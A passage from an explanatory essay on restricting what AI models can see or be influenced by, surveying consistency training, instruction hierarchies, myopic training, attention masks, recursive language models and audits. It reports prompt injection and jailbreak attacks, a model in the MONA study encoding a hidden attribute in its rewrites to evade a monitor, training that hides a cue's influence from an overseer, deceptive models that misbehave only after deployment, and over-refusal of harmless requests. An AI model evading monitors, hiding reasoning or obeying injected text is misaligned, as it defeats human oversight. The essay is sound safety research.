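The affected questions also differed from model to model, and on one benchmark the average correlation between two models' changes was zero. A tree built from one model therefore couldn't reliably predict where a different fast model would be unstable. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested models with their reasoning turned off, and more reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* also reports that even minimal, uninformative context changed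 the outputs of every model tested.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training is meant to reduce this kind of influence. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions and recorded its reasoning. They then added a cue to each question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and trained the model to respond as it had without the cue. They didn't need to know the correct answers, because they used the model's original responses as training targets.

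They trained the model on only one type of cue, a suggested answer, and tested several other types on new questions. Most rows of the table show how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. The "Are you sure?" and text-order rows show how often the model changed its answer. The control model had the same amount of extra training without cues.

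| Influence | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| The prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks an answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| The prompt includes an irrelevant fact | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The prompt argues for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
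| The order of two texts changes | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Training reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86%, and the effect of cues that weren't in training by 37% on average. When the training data used a single wording of the suggested answer instead of many paraphrases, the effect of the other cues fell by only 20%.

The weakest results are especially relevant to the tree, whose restriction was meant to keep persuasive arguments away from workers. After training, an argument for a wrong answer still swayed the model almost as much as before. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies faulty steps from the argument, whereas most other cues only push it toward an answer. Training also had almost no effect on the model's sensitivity to the order of two texts, perhaps because changing the order leaves no separate passage for the model to ignore.

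Developers can also train the network's internal values to match. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training the outputs. Both methods worked about equally well against suggested answers. Training the outputs of Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, from 67.8% to 2.9% on one benchmark.

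The model resisted more jailbreaks after output training than after internal training, but it also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two benchmarks, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after output training, and the model answered 75.5% of those harmless requests. After internal training, jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time, and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues hadn't included examples to discourage needless refusals, so a better mix of training data might reduce them.

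### Consistent, but still influenced

A model can be consistently wrong, so the quality of the targets matters. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples where the model had refused the plain request. According to a summary in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), models that already tended to agree with users became more likely to do so after consistency training. Using the tree's answers as targets would avoid reinforcing the fast model's existing faults, but the model would still learn any errors in those answers.

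Training on complete responses can also hide a cue's influence instead of removing it. If the target response never mentions the cue, training penalizes the model for mentioning it. Imran and colleagues found that when a cue still changed the model's answer, the model mentioned the cue less often after this training. That makes written reasoning less useful to an overseer. In one of their two models, the training also increased the influence of an incorrect answer from earlier in the conversation.

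Their alternative compares only how often the model gives the cued answer. Let r₀ be the rate without the cue and r the rate with it, and let t be 1 if a sampled response gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't. The response earns the reward

−(r − r₀)(t − r).

If the model chooses B in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it, a response that chooses B earns −0.21 and any other response earns +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on what else the response says, so the model can still mention the cue. This mostly worked, although one model mentioned the trained cue less often. The method needed 64 training questions, versus about 2,000 for the original, but it sampled 128 responses to each version of every question.

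Gupta and colleagues compared four methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three are described above. The fourth, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), trains the model to distribute its attention over the question the same way with and without the cue. All four methods made the models follow the cue used in training less. But a cue that gave the correct answer lost about as much influence as one that gave a wrong answer.

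This is a drawback for an assistant that should listen to well-informed users. It matters less when the model is copying a bounded worker, because text the worker never received shouldn't affect the answer, even if that text is correct. It matters again if developers choose the wrong text as c, because the model then learns to ignore evidence the tree would have used.

The dependence on position is worse for this purpose. Training always put the cue at the beginning of the prompt, and every method removed at least 80% of its influence when it was tested there. When the cue came after the answer options, the two methods that train internal values or attention removed only 14–28%. When it came at the end of the prompt, output training made Llama follow wrong cues more than it had originally. An attacker can choose where to put a sentence, so training has to vary its position too, and may still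 miss other variations that nobody thinks to include.

Gupta and colleagues also examined the few attention heads (parts of the network that move information between positions) that had carried cues to the answer before training. When a cue still caused an error after training, they replaced the values in these heads with values from the same question without the cue. This corrected 60–91% of the errors, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads, so these heads were still carrying cues to the answer. As with the suppressed Korean ability, later training might make this connection influential again.

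### Ranking instructions by source

Many assistants read messages from several sources, including the developer, the user and web pages. A web page might contain an instruction to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the developer's instructions, then the user's, then those from other sources. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, they usually trained the model to respond as it would have if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. This is consistency training with the lower-ranked instruction as c.

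The training improved resistance to attacks by as much as 63%, and by as much as 34% on types of attack it hadn't covered. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem by training the model never to follow instructions on web pages. This would be unhelpful if a user asked it to carry out the steps in an online guide.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that uses reinforcement learning. An attacking model writes a message that conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, tries it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it. Short programs, rather than another model, check whether the model in training still followed the higher-ranked instruction. This training increased GPT-5 Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%.

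Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the model, with a bonus for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. A monitor that checked the trained model's responses lowered this to 7.1%. Without the monitor, only 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained model worked, the same rate as in the name example. Attackers still succeeded on more than one task in ten because they made an average of 52 attempts per task.

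An attacking model also kept improving when it was trained against a fixed copy of the trained model. The trained model became slightly less useful in ordinary conversation, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and gives more weight to more serious violations. It also repeats the common diagnosis that language models have no mechanism for separating instructions from data. Better training examples can teach a model to treat the two differently, but the model still processes both the same way.

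Even a perfect ranking would be narrower than the restriction on workers. It would limit which text the model obeys, but a web page can also mislead the model with false claims or a persuasive argument. The user wants the model to use information from the page, so the model can't ignore it entirely.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Myopic training limits what an AI gains from affecting later steps but doesn't change what it can see. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a task that resembles a very small tree. A model first rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to grant the loan after reading only the rewritten version.

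The researchers made nationality predict the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the first step to maximize

reward for the rewrite + reward for the decision.

The model almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions scored higher than they could have without information about nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the rewrite described her finances favorably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the rewrite warned that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities across the test set greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that nationality was affecting its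 decisions.

So the hidden information reached the decision step even though that step never received the original application. Shorter messages wouldn't prevent this, because the decision needed only one bit, which even a two-word message can carry. A tree could develop similar codes if reinforcement learning rewarded its workers for the final result.

The myopic version rewarded the rewrite only for how good it looked, leaving out the reward for the decision. Training then gave the model no incentive to send hints, and swapping nationalities no longer affected its score. For tasks where early steps need to prepare for later ones, an overseer can add to the reward its own estimate of how useful a step will be, but the estimate mustn't depend on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a fixed second model, the hints returned.

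Myopic training removes one reason for a model to plan across steps, but the model may still do so for another reason, such as a goal it already has. It also doesn't protect against bad answers that earn a high reward in a single step. This limits its value for a fast model that answers everything in one step. It would help more if the model also held long conversations or acted on a computer. Myopic training also prevents the model from learning good strategies whose early steps the overseer doesn't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think better monitoring is usually enough.

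### Blocking attention

Developers can also build a restriction into the network. Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text as a sequence of positions. In each layer, every position collects information from itself and earlier positions. If sᵢⱼ is the score that position i gives to position j, then the share of attention that i gives to j is

exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

An attention mask sets chosen scores to minus infinity, which makes their shares of attention exactly zero. A mask could stop the positions where the model writes its answer from reading the applicant's name. No input can undo this, because the program applies the mask regardless of what the model learned.

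But the name can still affect the answer indirectly. If the dates come after the name, information about the name can pass to a date's position in the first layer and from there to the answer in the second. To remove the name's effect entirely, developers must block every such route. The model then has to process the dates as if the name weren't in the file, which amounts to a separate call with a shorter input. Developers also need to keep the dates' position numbers independent of the name's length, or those numbers would reveal it.

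An input that is only partly blocked can still influence a model's answer. Irpan and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. While the model read each prompt, they replaced its internal values with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then resisted the suggestion in 86% of cases, up from 49%, but in only 65% when they replaced the values in a single layer. They attribute the remaining failures to factual mistakes or to the model looking back at the suggestion while writing its answer, after the replacement had stopped.

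Someone or something also has to choose what to block. If another model reads the whole file and picks one of 16 passages to base the answer on, its choice can carry up to four bits of information about the rest of the file. That is far less than the whole file contains, but in the loan experiment one bit was enough to ruin the decision.

The drawback is that the model can't use blocked text even when the task requires it. If a line says that a job ended "two years after the move to Leeds" and the date of the move is in a blocked passage, the model can't work out when the job ended. A mask that actually cuts off most of the file therefore stops the model from connecting distant passages.

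### Controlling where the network learns

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to restrict which parts of a network learn from which data. Training normally uses each example to adjust the whole network. In a simple form of gradient routing, the adjustment to part r after example z is

−η · αᵣ(z) · gᵣ(z),

where g is the usual direction of adjustment, η is the step size, and α is 1 if that part may learn from the example and 0 if it may not. If developers set α to 0 everywhere except in one region, the example can change only that region.

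This restriction applies only to learning. The masks don't change the values the network computes, so every part can still use information from the whole input. A model trained this way could fail the name test as easily as any other.

Routing could still help with weaknesses that training adds. Developers might confine everything the model learns from manipulative essays to one region, then remove that region before anyone uses the model. Those essays would then never have directly adjusted the remaining parts. But the remaining parts could learn the same reactions from examples that nobody labeled as manipulative, or already have them from earlier training. Developers would also lose anything useful that the removed region had learned. The method therefore depends heavily on people knowing in advance what the model will learn from which data.

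### Reasoning in chunks

A model that writes out its reasoning usually keeps all of it in its context. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) instead has the model reason in chunks of fixed size, for example 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the program deletes the context and starts a new prompt with a short piece of text from that chunk, such as its last few tokens. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to put what it needs to continue in that text.

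The program enforces the limit, so no text can persuade the model to exceed it. The model can never see all at once an argument that needs 50,000 tokens to become convincing. But the limit is far looser than the one on workers. Christiano was already uncomfortable with seven words, and 8,000 tokens can hold several thousand words. If every new prompt repeats the user's whole document, the restriction applies only to the model's reasoning, and anything in the document can still affect each chunk.

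Like the rewritten loan application, the carried-over text can pass along hidden information. If training rewards the final answer, it reinforces anything in that text that raises the reward, including hints a reader wouldn't notice. Adding myopic training would weaken this pressure, but the model might then carry over less of what later chunks need.

Unlike most restrictions, this one saves computation. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the amount of text in view. Reasoning for 96,000 tokens at once takes 96² = 9,216 units, while 12 separate chunks of 8,000 take 12 × 8² = 768, ignoring the text carried over. Developers therefore have a reason to use chunks even if they don't care about safety. *InftyThink+* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason over several shorter contexts. The restriction makes the model worse at problems where it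 needs an earlier detail that it didn't carry over.

To also restrict what the model can read, the program would have to give each chunk a different part of the document. The model could then read only the current part and the carried-over text. Information could still leak through the carried-over text, but that text's length would strictly limit how much.

If a real cut leaves no route from the name to the answer, and testers keep the model's random choices the same, swapping the name can never change the answer. A single change in a billion pairs would mean that the developers had overlooked a route. With a trained restriction, the true rate of changes could still be about 0.3% after 1,000 pairs without one, and that figure would apply only to similar names in similar files. But a model with a real cut no longer reads the whole input before giving that answer, so it is a bounded worker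 again for the questions the cut protects.

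## Keeping part of the tree in use

Developers can replace only the tree's workers with a model, or deploy the fast model and still run the tree on some inputs.

### Distilling only the workers

Suppose a model learns how H responds to each permitted input, and the tree continues to split every question at answer time. Each call still receives an input in S, so testers can check every possible input, and investigators still have the tree's log. Using the model also saves H's time, since people would need about 728 hours to produce one answer at thirty seconds per call.

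But the system then has to make many calls again. If each call takes half a second, 87,381 calls in a row take about 12 hours. Calls on the same level don't depend on one another, so with enough hardware they can run in parallel, and all nine levels take about five seconds.

More hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The tree makes 87,381 calls for every one the fast model makes. Its two-word workers read about 175,000 words in total, 175 times as many as a fast model reads in a thousand-word message. The true ratio of computation probably lies between these two ratios, because even a very short call has some fixed overhead.

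### Recursive language models

The closest current systems are recursive language models, although they are designed to handle long inputs rather than to resist attacks. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the user's prompt as a variable in a programming environment. A root model receives the prompt's length, a short excerpt from its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes code that searches the prompt, splits it into pieces and calls a model on them. The variable works like one of Christiano's pointers, because the root can pass text to another call without reading it.

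The table shows scores and average costs per task for GPT-5 alone and for GPT-5 as the root of a recursive system that used GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | One level of sub-calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large codebase | 24.0 ($0.13) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0.0 (input too long) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
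| Labeling and counting nearly every entry in a list | 44.0 ($0.14) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
| Comparing nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 ($0.16) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On tasks GPT-5 could also attempt directly, the recursive system cost at most about four times as much on average and scored much higher. The median recursive run cost less than the median direct run, but some very expensive runs where the system struggled to find an answer raised the average. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, made thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions.

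More levels don't always help. Qwen3-Coder's score on the codebase questions fell from 66 without sub-calls to 44 with three levels, partly because its programming errors spread through the sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with two other models, also reports redundant sub-calls, long delays and rapidly growing token use.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from splitting up the work. According to *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), storing the prompt outside the model's context raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy on codebase questions from 20% to 53.8%, and adding sub-calls raised it only to 59.8%. Sub-calls matter more when the answer depends on nearly every line, as in the pair comparisons, where GPT-5 scored 43.9 without them.

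### Where the bound breaks

These systems are practical to run partly because they split the input into much larger pieces than Christiano envisioned. A sub-call in the original system can read about 500,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel. The root also sees more as it works, because its history keeps all the code it has written and the beginning of whatever that code prints. An attacker who writes the opening of a document can reach the root immediately through the excerpt it sees. If that text corrupts the root, the attacker can influence the code that directs every later call.

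The sub-calls also put their results in one shared store, which *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes as an unstructured buffer. A corrupted sub-call can leave a long, persuasive reply there, and the root may read it or pass it to other calls. A low-bandwidth overseer would block such a reply because its rule limits replies as well as questions.

Some later designs remove part of the problem. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) periodically replaces the root with a fresh one and passes it saved results. With GPT-5-mini, this raised accuracy on one long-context benchmark from 14% to 38%, and the average cost across four benchmarks was about $0.32 per task. The fresh root doesn't receive the whole history, but the saved results could still contain an attack. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*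 (2026), each subproblem gets its own context and returns only an answer, but the root still receives the full prompt.

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, come closer to a tree with a fixed bound. They don't let the model write the code that controls the process. A fixed program splits the text and combines the results, and it calls the model only on the pieces at the bottom. If a text has n tokens, each split makes k parts and a piece may hold at most τ tokens, the number of levels is at most

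log(n/τ) / log(k), rounded up.

A document of 100,000 tokens, repeatedly split four ways until no piece exceeds 1,000 tokens, needs four levels and 256 calls. The document's contents cannot change how the program splits it. The fixed program also performed better than the original recursive design in 29 of 36 comparisons and reduced delays by a factor of up to 4.1.

Roy and colleagues require only that each piece fit in the model's context window. Developers could make the pieces much smaller, but reading a 100,000-word document once in two-word pieces takes 50,000 calls. A fixed program also can't replace H's judgment about which subquestions to ask, so it suits tasks such as searching and counting better than deciding whether a plan is wise.

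### What isolation does to learning

None of these results shows whether a model with a narrow view learns safer behavior than one that reads everything. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of this question. They trained small transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit. One model read the full record of the calculation as it worked, while the other saw only the current subproblem.

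Both models were nearly perfect on calculations no longer than those in training. On calculations 25–50% longer than the training limit, the isolated model got 99.3% right and the other got 24.5%.

Yang and colleagues then planted shortcuts. In one experiment, they made a value from deep inside the calculation always match the final answer during training. After they broke this link, the model that read everything gave the planted value 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7% of the time, while the isolated model was right 87.3% of the time.

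The isolated model never sees the surrounding text, so changing that text can't cause an error on a subproblem it has already learned to solve. The model that reads everything could also learn a rule that ignores the surrounding text, and Yang and colleagues prove that representing such a rule takes only modestly more parameters. But training may produce a simpler rule that fits the examples and depends on that text.

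The guarantee doesn't cover new subproblems. On calculations more than five times the training limit, the isolated model's accuracy fell to 76.4%, and some of the subproblems were longer than any it had trained on. Two-word workers could avoid this, because training can cover every input in S. The experiment used tiny models and synthetic arithmetic. Even the model that read everything wrote out its steps, so the experiment doesn't test a fast model that answers directly. But it gives developers a reason to keep workers separate even if nobody is attacking them.

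### Auditing a random sample

Developers who can't afford the tree on every query could deploy the fast model and have the tree check a random sample. Suppose the fast model answers a million queries and fails on 100 of them. If the tree audits 1% of the queries and recognizes every failure it checks, the expected number of detections is

100 × 0.01 = 1.

Each failure has a 99% chance of escaping the audit. The chance that the audits find no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

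The audits still help developers estimate the average failure rate. If all 10,000 are clean, developers can be 95% confident that the million queries contain no more than about 300 failures. Unlike tests before deployment, the audits sample actual use, so the result doesn't depend on how realistic the test inputs are.

Auditing a sample of queries with the tree also helps against a deceptive model that misbehaves only after seeing news from after its training, since the same news will appear in audited queries. The model can't behave well on only the audited queries unless it can predict which ones the tree will check. Developers should therefore choose the sample unpredictably, preferably after the model has answered. A clean sample still doesn't rule out the model misbehaving later.

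Based on the earlier range for the tree's compute, running it on even a 1% sample adds between 1.7 and 874 times the compute of running the fast model. An audit could instead use one worker with four copies of the current model, for a total of five calls, which would add only about 5%. But those copies are more likely to miss the same problems as the fast model.

How long it takes to detect a failure depends on traffic. In this example, audits find one failure per million queries on average. With a billion queries a day, they would find one about every minute and a half, but with a thousand a day, finding one would take almost three years.

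### Low stakes and high stakes

An audit finds a failure only after the user has the answer. That delay may be acceptable for a mistranslated menu, but not for an order that shuts down a power grid.

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or take control from people. Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes setting as one where catastrophic outcomes are possible and avoiding worst-case failures is important.

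In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions before the model can learn from new data, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to the order of

ρk√T.

The average loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, ignoring a constant factor. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, the average loss is about 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. The bound is useless if a single decision can lose everything.

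Such a bound has been proved for simpler, convex training problems. Christiano thinks it is reasonable to expect a similar bound for neural networks, though he can't prove it. His argument also assumes a good training signal, and audits that label only 1% of decisions would provide that signal slowly.

Low stakes alone don't make a system safe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still cause great harm there if people couldn't understand the steps. Audits would have the same weakness if the tree approved any step that looked harmless on its own.

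### Choosing which inputs go to the tree

When a mistake would be irreversible, the tree needs to answer before anyone acts. Developers could send consequential or unusual queries to the tree and leave the rest to the fast model. This can prevent a failure instead of finding it later, but only if something reliably recognizes those queries.

Suppose 100 of a million queries are consequential, and that a router, which decides where each query goes, catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The tree then runs about 1,100 times, mostly on harmless queries, and one consequential query still goes to the fast model.

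That calculation treats the router's errors as accidents. A router that reads whole messages is as exposed as the fast model, so a text that corrupts the fast model might also make the router classify the query as routine. A router made of two-word workers would be harder to attack, but it would need at least 500 calls to read a thousand-word message once.

A simpler approach is to look at what the fast model is about to do. A fixed program can hold every payment above $1,000 and every deletion of a backup until the tree has checked it, and no argument in a message can change the rule. But an attacker could split $45,000 into 50 payments of $900. Harmful advice or code may also look routine until someone uses it. A complete set of rules would have to define catastrophes, and Christiano wrote that he didn't quite know how to formulate them.

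Unusual inputs are no easier to recognize. "Seven green ladders" consists of ordinary words, so a message containing it may look normal to any detector that doesn't share the fast model's weakness. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda studied has a more principled test, but that test needs a list of models, which ordinary networks lack.

### A rival that distills everything

One objection to all three arrangements is that a competitor who distills the whole tree can answer more cheaply and quickly. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. To keep the average cost within ten times the fast model's, developers could send about one query in 19 to the tree if cost depends on the number of words read, but only one in 9,700 if every call costs the same.

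That may be enough if only a small share of decisions can cause irreversible harm. Most requests to an assistant are for things like wording an email or summarizing a meeting, where people can correct a mistake later. For large investments or changes to a power grid, people already accept long reviews, so a slower answer matters little. Recursive language models show that splitting up the work can be competitive when the pieces are large, although nobody has shown this for pieces small enough to satisfy Christiano.

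The reply is weakest when a decision is consequential and urgent. A system that defends a network may have less than a second to block an intruder, and the tree would need about five seconds even with all the hardware it could use.
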